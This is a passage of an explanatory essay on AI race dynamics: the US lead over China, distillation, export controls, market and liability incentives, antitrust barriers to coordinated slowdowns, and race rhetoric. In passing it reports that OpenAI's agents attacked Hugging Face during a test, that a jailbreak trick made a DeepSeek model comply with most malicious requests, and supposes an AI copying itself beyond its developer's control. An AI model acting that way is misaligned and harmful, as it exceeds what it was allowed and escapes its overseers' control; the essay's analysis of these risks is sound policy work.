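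Anthropic's paper offers some evidence that Chinese developers are careless. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But these tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, and are weak evidence about whether its developer would keep control of a much more powerful one. American safeguards did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

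The assumption that speed guarantees victory favours racing, because the added danger is justified only if speed greatly lowers the chance of losing. In the main example, if the rival still had a 14 per cent chance of winning against a leader that hurried, going fast would be worth 0.7905, slightly less than the 0.7925 for going slowly.

The rival can make the same calculation. Suppose that two equal states with enmity of 0.5 have even chances of winning when both hurry or both take care, and that one that hurries alone always wins. Each can expect 0.64 if both hurry and 0.71 if both take care. If only one hurries, it can expect 0.85 and the other 0.43. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by hurrying whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than they would under a common rule.

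### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese models are roughly half a year to a year behind American ones, according to the best estimates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average gap of seven months from the research group Epoch AI, which compares models by public release date. The article adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In May Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months", and it believes tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

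The gaps between American companies are smaller than the country's lead over China, rarely more than a few months by Amodei's estimate. This weakens the case for seeking a larger national lead. That lead would allow more time for safety work only if the leading American companies slowed down together, because OpenAI cannot safely slow down if it fears that Anthropic will overtake it.

It is also unclear whether China is catching up. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Qian argues that evaluations over the past year consistently show Chinese models behind, and that people in Washington mistake other strengths for progress at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot use it for advanced AI without enough advanced chips.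 It trains many scientists, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Its supposed advantage in data is also doubtful, since developers in both countries train on largely the same internet.

Anthropic adds in its paper that neither side can win the competition for good. That makes it less obvious why a lead of a few months should matter. If a country three years behind is in the position of Amodei's swordsmen, a country six months behind may just have slightly worse weapons. His argument is much stronger if AI systems that improve themselves can turn a lead of months into one of years. Even if they can't, a short lead can matter in some fields. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to find weaknesses in American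 infrastructure before anyone repaired them.

### What copying, theft and published models take back

The United States would have a longer lead over China if Chinese developers could not distil American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises, calculates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that unauthorised distillation cuts that lead in half, by 6.5 months.

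These figures are rough and the evidence on distillation is scarce, but the figures suggest that a leader can give up a lot of computing power and stay ahead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if the relationship is steady, each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. American developers that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three months. A different study, which Anthropic cites, estimates that the United States would have an 11-fold advantage over China's AI sector, but only if it tightens its restrictions. On the same scale, that would be a lead of about 11 months.

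Companies have tried to stop the copying. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of harvesting 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that copiers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. But resellers in China still offer access through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Programming skill is especially hard to protect, because a customer has to see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and a copier can check the code by running it.

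ChinaTalk suggests that the total benefit of following is probably more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of it. Spies can steal trade secrets or a finished model. Researchers read about promising techniques and hear about others at parties in San Francisco. Specialised training data also becomes much cheaper a few months after American companies first buy it. A sudden theft could remove the whole lead in a day, so it would matter far more than this steady leakage.

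Open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine their behaviour, also help followers, because anyone can download and adapt them. NDTV notes that Chinese companies have published such models, as have Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. These releases probably shorten the American lead less than distillation does, because the leading American companies keep their best models private. They matter more for misuse, because a terrorist could download a capable Chinese model and remove its safeguards, and a better American model would not make that terrorist less dangerous.

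This copying makes China less likely to overtake America if America slows down. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held back each release for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This applies less to a follower that has already caught up, since it no longer depends on the leader.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead

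Getting ahead in order to be careful makes sense only if the leader then becomes careful, which Qian doubts would happen. The people she asked in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough, and she infers from American efforts to slow China's progress that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way always has a reason to put off being careful. The current lead is already longer than most safety tests take, and Trump cites it as a reason to press on.

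The conduct of companies is less one-sided. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Later that month, the company revealed that it had delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). If Amodei is right that American companies are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, the delay equals an eighth to a quarter of that lead. That is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but the United States gave up much less because its other developers could carry on.

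Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions now. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included every relevant party would have his support. Amodei also objects to a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes developers can build it safely, so his answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of China.

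### Whether a longer lead makes the rival more dangerous

If the United States tries to get ahead, China might respond by trying harder too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judged that China was probably not yet racing for superintelligence, and an American programme openly aimed at dominance could change that. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy moved from preventing the misuse of AI in general to slowing China, through sweeping export controls that began in October 2022. Chinese officials have little reason to believe that such measures are only about safety.

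In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a policy that doubled both would leave the danger unchanged, and one that raised enmity faster than the lead would increase it. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a lead large enough to threaten China's nuclear deterrent could also provoke an attack.

Anthropic argues that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead, because China then has more to gain from an agreement. Events in September 2026 gave this argument mixed support. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents while the United States was ahead, but Trump gave the American lead as his reason for refusing closer cooperation. A lead may therefore reduce the leading country's willingness to negotiate, even if it makes the other country more willing.

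### Protecting the lead without haste

Export controls slow the rival, so in principle they let the leader take more care without falling behind. In the main example, if they cut the chance of China overtaking a careful America from 30 to 15 per cent, slowing down would become the better choice even with enmity of 0.5. Cutting the chance to anything below about 19 per cent would be enough.

Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. China can train its own researchers and build its own power stations, but depends on foreign machinery to make the best chips. An analysis in Anthropic's paper estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.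 Executives at Chinese AI companies have named the shortage of chips as a major constraint.

The controls have gaps. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing restricted chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the rules cover the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad. Amodei wants to close this route as well, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and Mowshowitz counts three bills in Congress that Amodei supports.

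Some critics fear that export controls will push China to develop its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that China had been investing heavily in chips for years before the controls began and still lags far behind. When the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched some American models at lower cost in early 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made the controls more important. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions that weaken its Chinese competitors, so its estimates deserve more scrutiny than those of a neutral party.

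The American government has not consistently followed this advice. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes a letter in which security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called an earlier relaxation of the controls "a strategic misstep". The administration later approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. A government that sells chips to its rival while refusing to slow its own developers is relying on speed to protect its lead, which is more dangerous than restricting chip sales.

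## The case that competition can make AI safer

Competition can also give developers a reason to be careful. Customers who distrust one company's product can switch to a rival's. A company may copy a competitor's precautions to avoid looking worse, and having several developers of similar strength may keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. People who make these arguments can accept that companies feel pressure to hurry and still think other pressures can outweigh it.

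### When customers, staff and courts punish carelessness

In most industries, companies have selfish reasons to make safe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, group these reasons under markets, liability law and regulation. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. Insurers can also charge careless companies more. The paper gives this combination as the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety.

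Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the market part of this argument in response to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. He said developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

Staff can apply pressure too, and they know more than customers do. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay soon afterwards, though he gave other reasons for it.

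Customers can even remove a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier game between developers A and B, a reckless developer with a careful rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 1. If customers move 1.5 points of value from the reckless developer to the careful one, both get 2.5. That is less than the 3 from mutual care but more than the 2 from mutual recklessness, so each developer does better by being careful whatever the other does. Any shift of more than one point has this effect. But if both developers are reckless, customers who need the product have no careful developer to switch to.

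Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make developers more likely to all be careful. Developers trust each other to be careful, gain a lot if everyone is, and lose a lot if nobody is. They also lose little if they are careful when others are not, and gain little if they are reckless when others are careful. Companies can meet these conditions and still compete on price and performance. American nuclear power companies, for example, set up an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. It is generally considered more successful than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

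### What buyers cannot see and companies cannot pay

These incentives are weaker for AI, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Customers cannot see a product's risk of causing a rare catastrophe, and the developer may not know it either. Some dangers arise before a product is on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so no customer had chosen to take that risk. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore much stronger for faults that appear in everyday use than for rare disasters.

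Courts can make companies pay for some harms that customers ignore, but they cannot collect more money than a company has. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and a disaster would cost the public $5,000 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of disaster from 1 to 0.5 per cent saves the public $25 billion on average, but it saves the company only $0.5 billion, because the company can lose at most $100 billion. If the precaution costs $2 billion, a company that cares only about profit will not take it. Insurance does not solve this problem if the damage is more than insurers can pay.

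In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law. He also argues that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Askell and colleagues add that the market and the courts may react too slowly if progress is very fast. A company that suddenly moved years ahead of its rivals might be able to seize resources or undermine competitors before customers or judges could respond.

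### When competition speeds up release and when it delays it

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose whether to release a product in the first of two periods or wait until the second. A company that releases early immediately finds out whether its product is safe, and withdraws it if it is not. A company that waits can test its product before release. The test never rejects a safe product but may miss an unsafe one. An early product that proves safe keeps more than half of the market when a rival's product arrives in the second period.

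An example with invented numbers shows how the first-mover advantage matters. A safe product earns 100 per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1,000. Each product has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and testing is perfect. Releasing at once brings an average loss of 10 in the first period (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000), so the companies do best together if both test first. Each can then expect 49.5 over the two periods, compared with 44.5 if both release early. If only one releases early, the results depend on how much of the market it keeps:

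| Share the early company keeps | Payoff for releasing early while the rival tests | Payoff for testing while the rival releases early | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55.7 | 33.3 | Both release early |
| 60% | 47.6 | 41.4 | Both test, or both release early |
| 55% | 43.6 | 45.5 | Both test |

At 70 per cent the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and early release creates a 19 per cent chance that at least one unsafe product reaches the public. At 60 per cent they are in an assurance game, in which each releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

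AI companies use similar methods, so their products may share flaws, which can make a race more likely. If one company's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the company can expect a strong competitor later and gains more from a head start. In the example, if the company that releases early keeps 62 per cent of the market, both companies might still test when their products' flaws are independent, but both release early when their products always have the same flaws.

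Shared flaws can have the opposite effect when testing is unreliable, because each company can then learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe. Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 12.5 per cent chance of being unsafe. Tests catch 80 per cent of unsafe products, and a company that releases first keeps 60 per cent of the market. Each company can expect a payoff of 25 if both release early and 21.3 if both wait. If only one waits, it can expect 35, while the company that releases first can expect only 15. Each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait.

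Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the companies would earn more together by releasing early. The public might well prefer the delay, since testing first lowers the chance that an unsafe product reaches the market from 12.5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Competition makes this outcome safer, because the two companies would have released immediately if they had coordinated to maximise their joint profit.

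Competition makes no difference if companies have so much to lose that none would release early, or so little that all would. In the example with perfect testing, a company with less than 900 to lose would release its product untested even if it had no rival. A firm that cannot pay for the damage it causes may therefore be reckless however much competition it faces.

For a company without rivals, Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability according to how the company and its customers divide the benefits. If customers gain as much as the company earns, the company should pay for half of the harm. Paying for all of it would make the company too cautious, since it receives only half of the benefit. Two competing companies may still race to be first even if liability is set at the right level. To address this, Choi and colleagues suggest regulating releases directly or reducing first-mover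 advantages, for example by supporting open-weight models.

The model assumes that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That assumption would be false for an AI system that had copied itself onto computers its developer did not control. Waiting to learn from a rival's mistake also offers no protection if the mistake destroys both companies. Companies in the model choose only when to release a product, so the model cannot show whether competition makes them spend more or less on safety.

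### Rivals that copy good practice

Amodei's hope for a race to the top depends on imitation. He says that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that they match practices that attract good recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may say what they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits value.

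Safety policies seem to have spread this way. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In 2025 Amodei pointed out that no law had required the three companies to publish these policies, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. But governments were also asking for them, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish them. Some developers later weakened theirs, so a practice that spreads by imitation may not last.

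A more recent example came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could check how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, the White House Accord recommended similar measures. OpenAI's quick response fits the idea of a race to the top, but the company also had another reason to welcome outside scrutiny, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

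Companies can copy a promise more easily than they can keep it. By December, Zvi Mowshowitz was writing that the companies had given evaluators some access but not the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract of that size has a reason not to upset its client.

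### The cost of setting an example

A company has more influence over its rivals if it is ahead of them, but getting ahead requires more capable models, which makes the rivals hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but adds that a company can also lead a race to the top from behind, though less effectively. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing on both safety and capabilities, and drawing others into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

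In the main scenario of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers and 75 per cent with three. On those figures, a third developer that joined to set a good example would have to reduce the risk by nearly 30 per cent just to offset the risk added by its own arrival. If another company would have taken its place anyway, its arrival would add much less risk. The case for Anthropic's strategy therefore depends heavily on what the industry would have looked like without the company, which nobody can observe.

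A leader can also set a low standard, since its rivals only have to match it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticises Anthropic for first opposing SB 1047, the tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then giving it hedged support. Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. Anthropic's later support for SB 53 and its 2026 call for mandatory testing are stronger evidence for a race to the top, because both measures would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

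### Do appeals for safety protect the leading companies?

Some critics think the leading developers want safety rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argues that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. He sees their appeals for government intervention as requests for protection from competition, Hindustan Times reports. He has also called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and described their wish for an exemption from competition law as a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic.

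Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". He wrote this in a blog post that called Amodei's proposal the latest attempt by established companies to shape AI regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Sacks and Gomez are describing regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. Rules can help large companies because compliance takes up a smaller share of their revenue. A rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, judging by its sales in the first half of 2026, but a fifth of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. Legislators can avoid much of this disparity by exempting small developers,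 as California did when it wrote SB 53 for large ones.

By contrast, a limit on speed that held back only the most advanced models could let smaller companies catch up and reduce the leaders' advantage. A limit that also slowed the companies behind them would protect the leaders. The leaders would also benefit if they could design the tests that other companies' models had to pass. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when competitors can release their models.

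Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did for six weeks. But a company might accept a longer delay only if its rivals had to wait too, so it could ask for a common rule out of sincere concern about safety. It could also ask out of self-interest, and Gomez has a commercial interest in avoiding such a rule. These motives are a reason to examine a proposed rule closely, but they do not show whether it would make AI safer.

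### Antitrust law and an agreed slowdown

Antitrust law, which protects competition, could prevent developers from slowing down together. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

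Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk from AI, but a company could still face years of litigation and triple damages.

Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission for competing developers to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, was suspicious: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

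Others doubt that companies need a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they have different activities in mind. Official guidance from 2014 lets companies warn each other about technical cybersecurity threats, but Mondaq notes that it leaves open whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

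Regulators have reason to be wary when competitors discuss standards. Clubic reports that European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Competition might have produced cleaner cars. AI developers that met to discuss safety could make a similar agreement to do only the minimum.

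Legislation would avoid this problem. If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, they would not need an agreement among themselves. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Fewer racers or less concentrated power

Reducing the number of developers might make a race less dangerous, but it would leave more power with those that remained. If only one company had very powerful AI, its customers, and perhaps its government, would depend on it. If there were several suppliers, a government that objected to one company's conduct could turn to another. Competitors also have the skill and the motive to find each other's mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the problems they found.

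Having several developers also reduces the danger that one fault will disable many services. Choi and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used model could disrupt banks, hospitals and government agencies at the same time. But if all the leading models share the flaw, switching suppliers will not help.

A long lead lets a company be more careful, but Askell and colleagues note that the company could also use that lead to undermine its rivals. It would also have less market incentive to be careful, because its customers would have fewer alternatives.

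Suppose merging all the frontier developers into one would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent, and that a permanent seizure of power would be just as bad. The merger would then be a mistake if it raised the chance of such a seizure by more than 10 percentage points. Rivals offer better protection against tyranny than against accidents, because they can resist a company that tries to take control but may be unable to undo an accident it has caused. Someone who mainly fears accidents will therefore want fewer developers than someone who mainly fears tyranny.

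A common rule could slow all the developers without merging them, but the officials who enforced it would gain power. Its effect on competition would depend on who was already ahead. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. A rule that slowed everyone equally could make that dominance permanent. If the rule held back only the two leaders, others would catch up, and more companies would be competing from nearly equal positions if it later ended.

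## The case that talk of a race helps to create it

Governments and companies act on what they believe their rivals are doing, and those beliefs come partly from speeches, advertisements and headlines. Some critics therefore argue that people who describe AI as a race help create one. If the critics are right, the United States and China may be taking risks that neither would take if it understood the other better.

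### Talk with and without a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race. When they presented the paper at a conference, they sorted these dangers into three groups, according to Abel's *AAAI 2018 Notes* (2018). Race rhetoric alone can stifle public debate about AI and start a race. If there is also a race, developers may cut corners on safety and war becomes more likely. If someone wins, they may abuse their power.

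A race can also begin without public talk of one. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that American leaders acted partly out of fear that Nazi Germany was developing one. Germany's programme was in fact small, so a mistaken private belief had the effect that critics now attribute to public rhetoric. That fear does not fully explain the American programme, because the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

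More careful language would not prevent every race. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, the payoffs lead developers to cut safety whether or not anyone talks of a race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) claims that a race makes precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". A mere narrative has that effect only if people believe it and act on it.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI development as something other than a race, such as a project for the global good or one that requires cooperation on safety. They also suggested that talking about how powerful AI could become might itself be hazardous. This is awkward for people who warn about superintelligence, because a government can learn from the same warning how much it could gain by building it first. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* described both the danger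 and the gain.

### Who uses the argument

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025 and called the race between the United States and China for a decisive advantage a dangerous fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He adds that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. This last point limits the argument considerably, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers if American politicians stopped mentioning China.

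Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose writer is preparing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how companies have used the story of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, the California safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the federal AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules and new data centres.

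These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims against other evidence, such as government spending and the contents of China's plans. They do not show that the race is not real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

### Whether it is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) tests the phrase "arms race" against the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Military spending normally grows by about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent and can grow by as much as 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he puts the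 share at roughly 1 per cent and says the real competition is over which armed forces can adopt AI successfully.

Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. But Wallace's definition concerns total military spending, and an extra $1 billion adds only about 0.14 per cent to a $700 billion budget. Scharre is therefore right about the definition, at least for these years.

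His argument barely covers the race between companies, which pay for most AI development and mostly do not build weapons. He also accepts that military competition over AI is dangerous, partly because automation could make battles too fast for people to control.

Scharre adds that belief in a race could lead armed forces to use AI systems before testing them properly, and he advises governments not to claim that there is an AI arms race. As an example of haste causing accidents, he describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Because the pressure came from a funding deadline and not from fear of a rival, the case is evidence that skipping tests is dangerous, but not that talk of a race leads people to skip them.

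### Whether the race is worth winning

Katja Grace of AI Impacts objects to the arms race comparison for a different reason. In a conventional arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Writing in Time in 2023, she compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to run in case somebody clumsier runs first.

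Suppose Ann and Bob are on the ice. Reaching the shore first is worth 100, reaching it second is worth 50, and drowning is worth 0. Bob is certain to run, and his running alone has a 40 per cent chance of breaking the ice under both of them. If Ann walks, her expected payoff is 0.6 × 50 = 30. If she runs, she has an even chance of coming first, so a safe crossing is worth 75 to her on average. Running is the better choice unless it raises the chance of breaking the ice above 60 per cent. If coming second is worth 90, her expected payoff from walking rises to 54, and running is the better choice unless it raises that chance above about 43 per cent.

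Racing can therefore be rational even when the danger is great, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found for companies. Grace's conclusion is most convincing when coming second is nearly as good as coming first, or when one more competitor adds a lot of danger. She lists both among the facts that determine whether rushing makes sense, along with how much safety a slower pace adds.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes between whether people are racing and whether racing is in their interest. She imagines several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, although nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but that does not make it wise to race. The distinction matters because people use the race to justify endangering others, and to dismiss negotiation on the assumption that their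 rivals will never stop. Better evidence of the danger might persuade rivals to slow down if they are racing by mistake, but evidence alone will not be enough if racing serves their interests.

### What China is aiming for

China's official plans say much more about using AI than about building superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to Transformer, the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

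China specialists read these documents in much the same way. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led push to build AGI quickly would probably require.

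The companies are more ambitious. Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. Transformer argues that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years.

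Chinese companies also release models quickly, as Nikkei's count for September 2026 showed. They are clearly competing hard, but companies trying to sell AI to factories and phone users might release just as many models. Chinese researchers don't all mean the same thing by AGI. The usual Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", and prominent scientists such as Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao think AGI will require a body that can act in the physical world. Someone who believes this has less reason to spend everything on larger language models.

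The evidence suggests that Chinese companies want to reach the frontier, while the government mainly wants AI to spread through the economy. This fits poorly with the claim that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence, but it does not show that Beijing never will. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If a shortage of chips explains China's priorities, they could change when the shortage ends. A secret military project would also probably not appear in published plans. And American officials did not invent China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, which the Chinese government set as a goal in 2017.

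### When a belief makes itself true

Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School. The essayists worry less about whether the phrase "arms race" is accurate than that it could become self-fulfilling. Whether talk of a race can help create one depends on the strategic game the two sides are playing.

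In the assurance game described earlier, a country does better by being careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. Suppose that the United States and China are each 80 per cent sure, so both are careful. A year of alarming speeches falsely claiming that China is hurrying then lowers American confidence to 60 per cent, although nothing in China has changed. The United States now does better by hurrying, so it does. China sees this, loses confidence in turn and hurries too, which makes the claim in the speeches true.

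In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would make no difference, because each country would hurry anyway. People can therefore dismiss race talk as a symptom if they think AI is a prisoner's dilemma, but not if they think it is an assurance game.

Reassuring speeches may not undo the damage done by talk of a race. In the assurance game, even a country that plans to be reckless does better if its rival is careful. Promising restraint is also easy, so honest and dishonest governments alike would do it, and inspection would be more convincing.

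By the same reasoning, a government that boasts about racing harms itself abroad, because it gives its rival a reason to hurry. Politicians and companies probably talk this way because they are mostly speaking to people at home, who control budgets and vote on laws. "There's an open secret in DC," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Chinese government also hears this talk and cannot be sure that it is only for show.

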